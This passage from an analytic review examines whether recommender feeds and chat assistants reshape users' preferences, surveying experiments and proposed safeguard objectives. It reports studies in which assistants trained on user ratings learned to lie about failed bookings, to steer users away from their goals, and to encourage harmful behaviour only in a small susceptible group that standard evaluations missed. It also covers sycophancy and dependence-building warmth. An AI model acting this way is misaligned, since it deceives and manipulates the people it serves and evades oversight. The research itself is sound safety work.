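Feeds designed to reduce hostility can reduce it slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, reported slightly worse experiences, and showed no change in well-being. So a feed can make people less hostile without making them more satisfied, and engagement may rise or fall. Time spent doesn't measure how predictable people's clicks are, so it can't be used to test Stuart Russell's suggestion that clicks become easier to predict as people's views become more extreme.

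### Podcasts, videos and films

Feeds might change people's tastes as well as their political opinions. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied taste more directly in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, with about 850,000 Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, half saw podcasts chosen to match their musical tastes, and the rest saw podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country. The personalised group streamed 29% more podcasts, and its listeners chose from a narrower range of categories. The group also streamed about 10% more podcasts from parts of the app where the recommendations didn't appear, which could mean they had acquired a taste for podcasts.

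But the differences shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. If the recommendations did change people's tastes, the change mostly didn't last, though two weeks is a short time to develop a new taste. The experiment couldn't show whether a recommender learns to change people, because the company chose each person's recommendations in advance and didn't update them.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced personalised feeds with random posts for 2 million users and kept personalised feeds for 6 million others. Users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform. Kalra was mainly interested in toxic posts, especially those attacking minorities. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer of these over a month but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely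 to share the ones they saw. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points.

Kalra concludes that people's tastes are mostly fixed and that they look for what they like when the feed stops supplying it. For heavy viewers of toxic posts, this conclusion has the same problem as the Meta experiments, since the old feed may have helped form the tastes they kept after it changed. The results for light viewers are more informative. With random posts in their feeds, they saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but they didn't share more of them. Three extra posts a month is a weak test, but the result counts against the idea that people readily come to like whatever they see.

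Longer exposure may have a larger effect. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro and Gómez (2022) gave 110 people daily recommendations of varied electronic music for 12 weeks. They report that the recommendations made listeners more curious and may have weakened their attachments to the genre and their stereotypes about it. These listeners resemble the student who learned to like a difficult string quartet. But the researchers chose variety on purpose, so the study provides little evidence about feeds that select music for engagement.

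*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day Netflix experiment in 2025 with 8.5 million subscribers. Some kept the existing recommender, while others got each improvement as engineers released it. The second group watched 0.37% more hours and finished 1.3% more titles. Their share of positive ratings fell slightly, perhaps because people who play more titles include some they are less keen on. If the improvements had made people easier to please, we might expect them to have liked a larger share of what they played. The researchers' model assumes fixed tastes, so they weren't looking for changes in them.

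*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), a related Netflix study, lets tastes vary with what people have watched, but doesn't try to separate viewing that changes tastes from viewing that only reflects them. It estimates that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended whatever was most popular. It attributes most of the benefit of recommendations to matching titles with the right people, which suggests that a feed can gain a lot without changing what anyone likes.

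### The campaign that retrained a recommender

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed. It recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

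Luo and colleagues think the recommender had detected tastes it previously missed. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little data showing that they liked them. The campaign made it show them these videos, and its recommendations then changed. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07% over the following eight weeks. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to watch. Users also became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, which the researchers take as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos for each person.

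The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from no difference. The main effect is surprisingly large. Only about 16% more of the treated group than of the control group saw a reminder, so if those people account for the whole increase, one short video nearly doubled their late-night use that week.

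These records, like the YouTube music fan's listening record, would look the same if the campaign had given people new tastes. Users may also have become more willing to play what the feed recommends either because the feed improved or because they became easier to please. Luo and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the discovery explanation, but they didn't measure tastes separately from viewing or ask whether people were glad to have stayed up.

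Even so, the study documents part of the process that could lead a recommender to reshape preferences. Celebrity videos appeared in the feed, people responded, and the recommender kept acting on what it had learned. But the company's staff introduced the videos, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender changing people to earn more later, as some simulated recommenders did.

### What platforms would have to release

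None of these experiments shows that a feed made people easier to satisfy or predict, or that it changed them because its training rewarded the change. Platforms could test both claims, and Netflix's experiment already has much of the design needed. A company could keep some users on a non-personalised feed for a year, then show all users the same random selection of titles for a week. It would need to publish how often each group played, finished and liked those titles.

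To measure predictability, the company could also save a prediction model at the start and test it on both groups at the end. Suppose it initially gets 30 choices in 100 wrong for each group. A year later, it gets 24 wrong for people who had the personalised feed and 29 wrong for the others. Since the model and the titles are the same for both groups, the difference of 5 would come from changes in the users. Ordinary accuracy figures hide this part of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sum. The company would still have to survey people before and after about what they wanted, because clicks can't show whether they got what they had hoped for at the start.

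To find out why a system changes people, outsiders would need to know its reward function, its time horizon, and how the company decides which version to keep. Aridor and colleagues say that Netflix trains on signals such as plays and ratings because they indicate whether subscribers will stay, and that it tests each change separately. Choosing versions by their test results could favour long-term effects, like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

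The most direct test would be to train two recommenders that differ only in whether they are rewarded for later engagement, and assign users to them at random. If the one with the longer horizon sacrificed clicks at first, changed people's tastes more, and then made up the lost clicks because of those new tastes, that would be strong evidence that training had rewarded the change. Researchers would also need records of what each system showed and how likely it had been to show something else, so that they could estimate how many clicks it would have gotten without changing people's tastes. Researchers outside a company can't run this test because they can't change how the company trains its recommender. Browser extensions, like those behind Stray and colleagues' study and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), let them reorder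 what people see without the company's help, but don't give them control over training.

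## Evidence from chat assistants

People tell chat assistants what they want, and often ask whether they should want it. An assistant therefore has more chances than a video feed to talk someone out of a desire it can't satisfy. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking tool fails. If the assistant reports the failure, she will probably give it a thumbs down. It might get a thumbs up by lying that the flight is booked, by apologising so charmingly that she forgives it, or by persuading her that she would rather stay at home. A system trained on her ratings would get the same reward for all three, though only the persuasion changes what she wants.

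### Pleasing users and changing them

Researchers could test what the woman's rating reflects by showing the assistant's last reply to someone who wants the same flight but hasn't had the conversation. A charming apology would probably please this person too, but congratulations on staying home would not. This comparison can't distinguish manipulation from good advice, though, since the woman may have changed her mind because a storm really is coming.

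In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a booking assistant much like this one. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant often learned to lie that it had made the booking, but sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

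Two of the other tests rewarded the assistant for pleasing users without changing them. In one, users already wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement, so the assistant learned to encourage them. In the other, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In a further test, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made those who tried it enjoy the experience and give higher ratings afterwards, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. This test comes closest to rewarding the assistant for changing what someone wants, but Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic.

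The assistant could also single out the people most open to influence. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone who read 50 of its conversations at random would find, on average, one with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, because the assistant scored about the same as before training.

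No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Their results therefore concern quick influence within a conversation and provide little evidence about whether an assistant would learn to change someone over several months.

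### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, from about a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

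Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate cases were more common. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

The cases involving value judgements are the most relevant to preference reshaping. In one group of conversations, users kept asking whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. The assistant gave firm verdicts and told some of them to leave. Some users might have already decided to leave and only wanted confirmation, some might have come to care less about the relationship because of what the assistant said, and others might have ignored the advice. Most transcripts don't show what users valued beforehand or what they did next, so the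 researchers measured the potential for harm instead of harm itself. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a potential for harm but does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

In 0.048% of conversations, users said they had acted on a false belief, and in 0.018% they said they regretted sending a message the assistant had written. Sharma's team counted these as signs of actual harm and found none for value judgements. But their method could detect a change in someone's values only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation. Zinke's thorough reshaper, who changes people's meta-preferences before their wants, would leave them with nothing to regret, so this method would miss the most successful reshaping.

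Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it.

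These ratings are better evidence of pleasing people than of changing them. Most users in the flagged conversations were asking for validation or a verdict, so they may simply have liked getting what they asked for. The researchers also didn't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

High ratings don't necessarily shape the assistant, because developers usually train it on a model of people's preferences instead of raw thumbs up. Sharma's team tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model score them. Selecting high-scoring replies hardly changed the share of disempowering ones, so this model neither rewarded nor discouraged the behaviour that users had rated highly.

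People can also rate an assistant more highly when it has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots persuaded people in both directions. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against one, and they trusted AI more afterward. The experiment changed beliefs rather than desires, and later corrections reversed the effect.

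### Four weeks with a friendly model

The best evidence that assistants can change what people want comes from two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied models that seek relationships with their users by joking, claiming feelings and past experiences, and showing a personal interest in them. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from a language model's internal calculations, at five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

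In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of these models for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose the model's warmth, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

The table compares the warmer models with the colder ones in the main trial. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

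| Measure | Warmer models minus colder models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

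Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a heavy gambler may keep wanting to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues think something similar happened here, because the warmer models lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them, while people became sadder about the conversations ending.

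Using a warmer model for four weeks made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, which covered things like anxiety and loneliness. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a warmer model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Enjoyment of the warmer models fell by less than the drop from 11 points to 4 suggests. Their ratings fell by about 0.17 points per conversation, or roughly 3 points over the month. Ratings of the colder models rose by slightly more, which accounts for over half of the change. The warmer models were still more engaging at the end. Sadness rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to their model.

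About 45% of participants came to like and want their model more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The second pattern was common with colder models too. Kirk's team estimate that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer model instead of a colder one.

### Whether the new want is preference reshaping

The warmer models made people more likely to want something that the provider could supply cheaply and without limit. But preference reshaping requires satisfaction to rise, and these people enjoyed the conversations slightly less over time and ended up no healthier. A provider that counted return visits as satisfaction would probably still consider the models a success. These people were closer to Parfit's joyless addict than to the contented puzzle-lover, though the comparison with addiction is limited, since most participants still liked their model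 and 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

Desire theorists could disagree about whether the new want did these people any good. A summative theorist would count every wanted conversation as a benefit, and the stronger the want, the larger the benefit. On Singer's debit model, the conversations would only cancel debits that the assistant had created. Heathwood could ask whether people were still attracted to the conversations or just disposed to seek them out, which is close to the distinction psychologists draw between liking and wanting.

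The participants may also have learned something. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot might find out in four weeks that it suits her. A single session had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, but that doesn't rule out learning, because a single session teaches people less. Elster's test for telling learning from habit would be to take the model away and see whether people still want it. Kirk's team asked about intentions at the start and end of the four weeks, so their results can't distinguish the two.

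Other research suggests that people may return to a companion without expecting to enjoy it. In the interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that told them they were needed and pressed them to spend more time together. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Some users felt responsible for looking after their companion, which gave them a reason to return even if they no longer enjoyed it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also cites a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it.

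The trial by Kirk's team shows how training on approval could produce models like these, but not that it does, because the researchers set the warmth themselves. Developers who collected ratings only from first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for warmth and miss most of what followed. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on their scale, and attachment was strongest at 0.5. This trend doesn't prove that training on ratings was responsible, however, because companies may have made their models friendlier on purpose.

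### Teaching people to answer as the training expects

Developers could also change how people give ratings. Training on human feedback relies on a preference model, an assumption about how people decide which of two options is better. If people decide in some other way, the system will learn the wrong preferences from their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could get people to answer as the training assumes.

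Participants compared short routes in a driving game. Players lost 1 point per move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose two drivers start five moves from the goal. After three moves, one has collected two coins but is eight moves from the goal, while the other has collected none but is two moves from it. The first has the better score so far, −1 against −3, but can finish with only 41 points, compared with 45 for the second. In one preference model, people choose the route with the better score so far, while in another they choose the one that wastes fewer opportunities.

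The researchers tried showing people the relevant numbers, training them to use one of the two rules, and rewording the question. Showing the numbers and training both brought people's answers closer to whichever rule the researchers had chosen, while rewording had weaker effects. When the trained people moved on to a different game, only the simpler rule, based on the score so far, carried over.

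Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aimed to change how people express their preferences, not what they ultimately value. This is plausible in their experiment, because they had told everyone what coins and goals were worth. But nobody tells people what each outcome is worth when they rate a chatbot's advice about their careers, and nobody can directly observe what they value. If a new way of asking made their answers fit the preference model better, developers would struggle to tell whether people were expressing the same values more clearly or had started to care about different things.

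### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that secretly argues for one side can slowly change people's opinions without their noticing. For four weeks, 3,160 American voters used the researchers' own chatbot so that they would get to know and trust it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

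| | Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | Change in support for a monthly payment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys also gave no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was building up.

The main reason seems to be that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks of at least ten paid conversations a week, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had talked to the chatbot about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never had such a conversation. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations for them, which is still small. The whole group averaged only two or three of these conversations per person over the eight weeks,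 and the chatbot could mention basic income only in passing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that chatbots beat champion debaters and other skilled persuaders, mainly because they can quickly produce so much information. This gives open persuasion an advantage, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't fill a conversation about holiday plans with facts about basic income.

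Another test by Velez and colleagues suggests that subtle persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. They paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later.

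These results are evidence against the idea that an assistant could gradually give most of its users a want they never talk about, but they could miss a large effect on a few people. If hidden persuasion moved 2% of people by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average change would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for this experiment to detect. The assistant in the simulation by Williams and colleagues learned to target a group of that size, whereas Velez's chatbot used the same approach with everyone.

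An assistant also doesn't need to look for a chance to influence a user's desires if its influence comes from its manner, as with the relationship-seeking models, which were warm in every conversation. Nor does it need to look for one when the user mentions the desire herself, as the nurse did when she asked about the film course.

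## Proposed objectives and safeguards

Suppose a developer doesn't want an assistant to talk the nurse out of her film course to get a good rating. The developer has to decide whether to score the advice by her judgement before the conversation, her judgement afterwards, or someone else's. Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences a person has at the time, so a system can earn more reward by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives and find that each one either still rewards some objectionable influence or forbids too much.

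| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it can still reward | Good change it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Anything that leaves them approving | Change they don't yet appreciate |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holding them to old preferences, or to an ambition they will regret | Changes of mind |
| Natural-shift reward | Those they would have had without the system | Whatever those preferences favour | Improvement on that course |
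| Constrained real-time reward | Those they have at each moment | None, measured against the baseline | Any change the system causes |
| Myopic reward | Those they have now | Quick tricks such as clickbait | Anything that takes time to pay off |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Whatever serves that set | Whatever the designer overlooked |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Influence that beats or equals inaction by every set | Anything worse than inaction by even one set |

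Final reward encourages influence even more than real-time reward does, although it sounds sensible because people often judge events better in hindsight. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, influence was worthwhile only from the third step under real-time reward, but under final reward it is worthwhile immediately. A single video makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, who then scores it at 100, whereas doing nothing would have scored 10. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on human feedback comes close to final reward, since people compare answers after reading them, when any flattery has already had its effect.

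Natural-shift reward resembles the safe-shift penalty from Carroll's earlier simulations. If a teenager would have grown out of gangster films anyway, the system gains no reward by keeping him interested in them. But people's preferences can also change for the worse without the system's influence. If a man was already drifting towards gambling, the system would serve him as a gambler. Constrained real-time reward is stricter and allows only policies under which people's preferences change as they would have anyway. In most of the researchers' examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

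Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences. One candidate is the preferences people would have if they knew more and reasoned better. This is close to Sidgwick's account of a person's good and has the same difficulties.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can give a system a reason to change someone's preferences, even though it looks like the safest choice because the system ignores every later change in them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he will hate the life once he is living it.

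If the assistant's reward depends only on Derek's initial preferences, its best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing indefinitely. From then on, Derek scores each step of his life at −10. Those scores don't affect the assistant's reward, so its best policy would be the same even if he scored each step at −1,000.

A desire theorist who counts unconditional past desires might say that the assistant has benefited Derek, because he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. This claim is easier to accept for a person's greatest ambition than for everything he happened to want on the day the developer recorded his preferences.

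The assistant holds Derek to an ambition he no longer has. Initial reward can also stop people's preferences from changing, which researchers call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to turn him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

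Updating the record every year might not help. Bob would ask for more conspiracy videos each time, because the system had kept him wanting them.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD tries to allow beneficial influence without choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy passes the first test if, for every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have:

score of the policy by θ ≥ score of inaction by θ

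Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. From these policies, the system must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other unambiguously desirable policy scores higher by one set of preferences without scoring lower by another.

Suppose a boy scores a course of maths lessons at 2 and no lessons at 0, because he wants to pass an exam. If he came to love maths, he would score the lessons at 20. He would score lessons above no lessons either way, so a tutor may teach him even though the lessons could change what he wants. But if he could also come to resent the lost hours and score the lessons at −1, the tutor must not teach him, even if that change is unlikely.

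The rule often permits only inaction because each possible self has a veto. By the original Bob's preferences, every conspiracy video scores 110 points lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes them all. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the rule also forbids the AI trainer from nudging her off the sofa.

The more ways a system can change people, the more vetoes it faces. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives weight to preferences that only mistreatment could produce. For example, a tutor that could brainwash a boy into hating books would have to respect the wishes he would have if brainwashed, even if it never brainwashed anyone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that avoids a veto, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

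### Cutting the path through preferences

Instead of choosing whose preferences should judge a system's influence, some researchers try to stop the system from gaining by it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with arrows from causes to effects. An ordinary feed has two paths from its decision to its reward:

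posts shown → clicks

posts shown → the viewer's later opinions → clicks

The researchers say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a means to more reward. They prove that this incentive can exist only if a path in the causal diagram runs from the system's decision through that thing to the reward. If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards will create the incentive, though the diagram can't show how strong it is.

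One proposed solution is to reward a recommendation feed for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original viewer. Suppose he originally clicked on 50 of every 100 travel clips and 30 of every 100 crime clips, and six months of watching crime clips would raise his rate for them to 80. A feed rewarded for real clicks over a long enough period gains by making him a fan of crime clips. A feed rewarded for predicted clicks is still credited with only 30 clicks per 100 crime clips, however much he comes to like them, so it shows him travel clips.

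The model has to predict what the viewer would have clicked before the feed changed them. If the company trains it on data from people the feed has already changed, the reward will include the effects of that change. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if people saw it on its own.

With this change, the feed uses a version of initial reward, so it can also lock in old tastes. The viewer might get travel films long after he has tired of them.

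### Influence that earns no reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to systems that make many decisions in a row. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. People's preferences are one of their main examples. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

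To calculate the reward for an action, designers have to assume some other course for the person's preferences, one that doesn't depend on the action. The researchers suggest three ways to do this:

- Simulate how the preferences would develop under a policy that the designers trust.
- Write a rule for how such preferences normally drift.
- Keep the preferences as they are now.

In the simplest test, a software agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but the agent would have to push someone standing on the path into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

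If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short way, even if it pushed them in itself through a random error. A feed with this kind of objective wouldn't try to turn people into crime fans, but it would show crime content to anyone who became one, including people it had changed by accident.

Such accidents may be common. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the toy news site built by Krueger and colleagues, where readers grow more interested in whatever the site shows them. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty with good service seemed acceptable. The method slowed the drift in interests under all three assumptions about how preferences develop, without much loss of accuracy, but it never stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because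 it kept showing readers the same topics.

Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences ensures only that it gains nothing from changing them. It may still change them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Derek's assistant gains nothing from his hatred of poetry, but causes it by making him a poet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the posts he would find most interesting given his present views. A feed that chose posts only for their interest would radicalise him as reliably as one designed to do so.

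Their method is therefore safe only where preferences are what they call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. The small shift in the experiment on X fits this, though the experiment was short. The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because designers would need to know what affects people's preferences, measure those preferences, and estimate long-term effects that experiments can't isolate without further assumptions.

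### Asking people how they may be changed

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) objects that these methods ignore what people think of the changes to their preferences. Some users are glad that a feed has changed their tastes.

Two researchers propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish he didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish he liked them. People also have preferences about how they change. They may welcome a new taste that comes from learning but resent the same taste if a company set out to produce it in them.

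A recommender that could predict its effect on someone's preferences could ask permission before changing them. Film ratings already do something like this by warning viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from a user's viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she could mark the interest as a passing phase, and the recommender would stop treating that viewing as evidence of a new taste.

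Asking a viewer about each recommendation might not reveal much. A single crime clip has almost no effect, so he could reasonably agree to every one of the thousand clips that together change his taste. It would be better to ask him about the overall change, for example whether he would mind spending most of his evenings watching crime clips a year from now. But a system that could forecast this change would also have much of the information needed to cause it.

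Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more basic objection, that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first, like Zinke's thorough reshaper. They don't know how easy this would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. But a recommender's feed would influence her for longer than a walk past a restaurant.

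Asking people what they think of changes to their meta-preferences only repeats the problem at a higher level, because a system could influence those answers too. A company could stop this regress by recording people's answers before they first use its product and keeping to them. But this applies initial reward to meta-preferences, and people can outgrow their views about how they should change. As a compromise, the company could let people revise their answers after a delay and away from the product, which would make reshaping harder but not impossible.

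### Limits on the course of change

Kanwal and Tran would put limits on how people's preferences change over time. In Constructive Alignment, as they call it, a system tries to improve people's well-being, which it can only estimate, but may use only policies that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** The system doesn't set people's immediate wants too far against their goals, commitments and values.
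- **Reflective endorsement.** People looking back at the end don't much regret how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** Their preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** They don't become more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is of what people want, the more it keeps their options open.

Several conditions together could catch cases that one would miss. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a reshaper would pass that test if he left people delighted with their new wants. He might still fail on bounded influence if he had changed them a lot, or on epistemic integrity if he had falsely told them that the resort had flooded.

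The proposed formula for bounded influence is stricter than it first appears, because it adds up the gap between people's preferences and the baseline at every step. A change therefore keeps counting for as long as it lasts. Suppose a music service leaves a listener's liking for string quartets 1 point above where it would otherwise have been. If the limit is 50 points and each step is a week, the total reaches the limit after 50 weeks, even though the gap has stayed at 1 point. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but it caps the size of the gap at any one time, however slowly the gap developed.

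The formula is also too lenient in one respect, because it compares average preferences. If a feed is equally likely to move a political moderate ten points to the left or ten points to the right, the average doesn't change and the gap is zero. These are probably faults in a first draft and not in the idea. Kanwal and Tran present the idea as a sketch and leave open the baseline, the limits and how to measure each quantity. They also point out that staying close to a baseline without the system is the wrong aim if people were already heading towards addiction or violence.

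### Assistants that keep people in the past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models lock-in across a whole society. Everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of its user's values. Conditions in society change, and people gradually adjust their values to suit them. But the assistant keeps pulling its user towards the average, which is always somewhat out of date. If conditions change at a steady rate, people end up behind them by this number of steps:

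lag = (pull + updating speed) / (updating speed × learning speed)

The updating speed is how fast the assistant revises its picture of the user, and the learning speed is how fast people adjust on their own. The model's standard settings for these are 0.1 and 0.05. With these settings, people lag 20 steps behind without any pull from an assistant, 40 steps with a pull of 0.1, and 120 steps with a pull of 0.5. Raising the updating speed to 0.5 reduces the lag at a pull of 0.1 from 40 steps to 24.

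Users may not notice that they are falling behind. In the model, the gap between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them doesn't depend on how strongly the assistant influences the user, so an assistant with a strong influence seems to understand its user just as well as one with a weak influence. People keep trusting it while both lose touch with the world. The researchers call this a trust trap and think sycophancy would make it harder to escape.

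They prove that in their model, when conditions change steadily, a stronger pull from the assistant always leaves people worse off. This follows largely from their assumption that the assistant can only draw people's values back towards the past, so it could never help someone learn faster, as a good tutor might.

### Who sets the standard

In the model, conditions at any moment also determine a best set of values, and people score higher the closer their own values are to it. The fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach would score well, while a woman who still wanted an education after her society had turned against educating women would score poorly. The researchers say that they are making no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Still, a developer who tuned an assistant to score well in this model would encourage the kind of adaptation that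 Elster, Sen and Nussbaum distrusted.

Someone has to choose a standard for each of the other proposals too, whether by picking the baseline, deciding what is delicate or setting a limit on change. By default, this will be the company that runs the system, and a strict standard may reduce its engagement, as in Carroll's earlier simulations. Users could set their own limits, but the system might already have influenced them. Kanwal and Tran call their conditions meta-preferences, but designers would write them, possibly without asking anyone.

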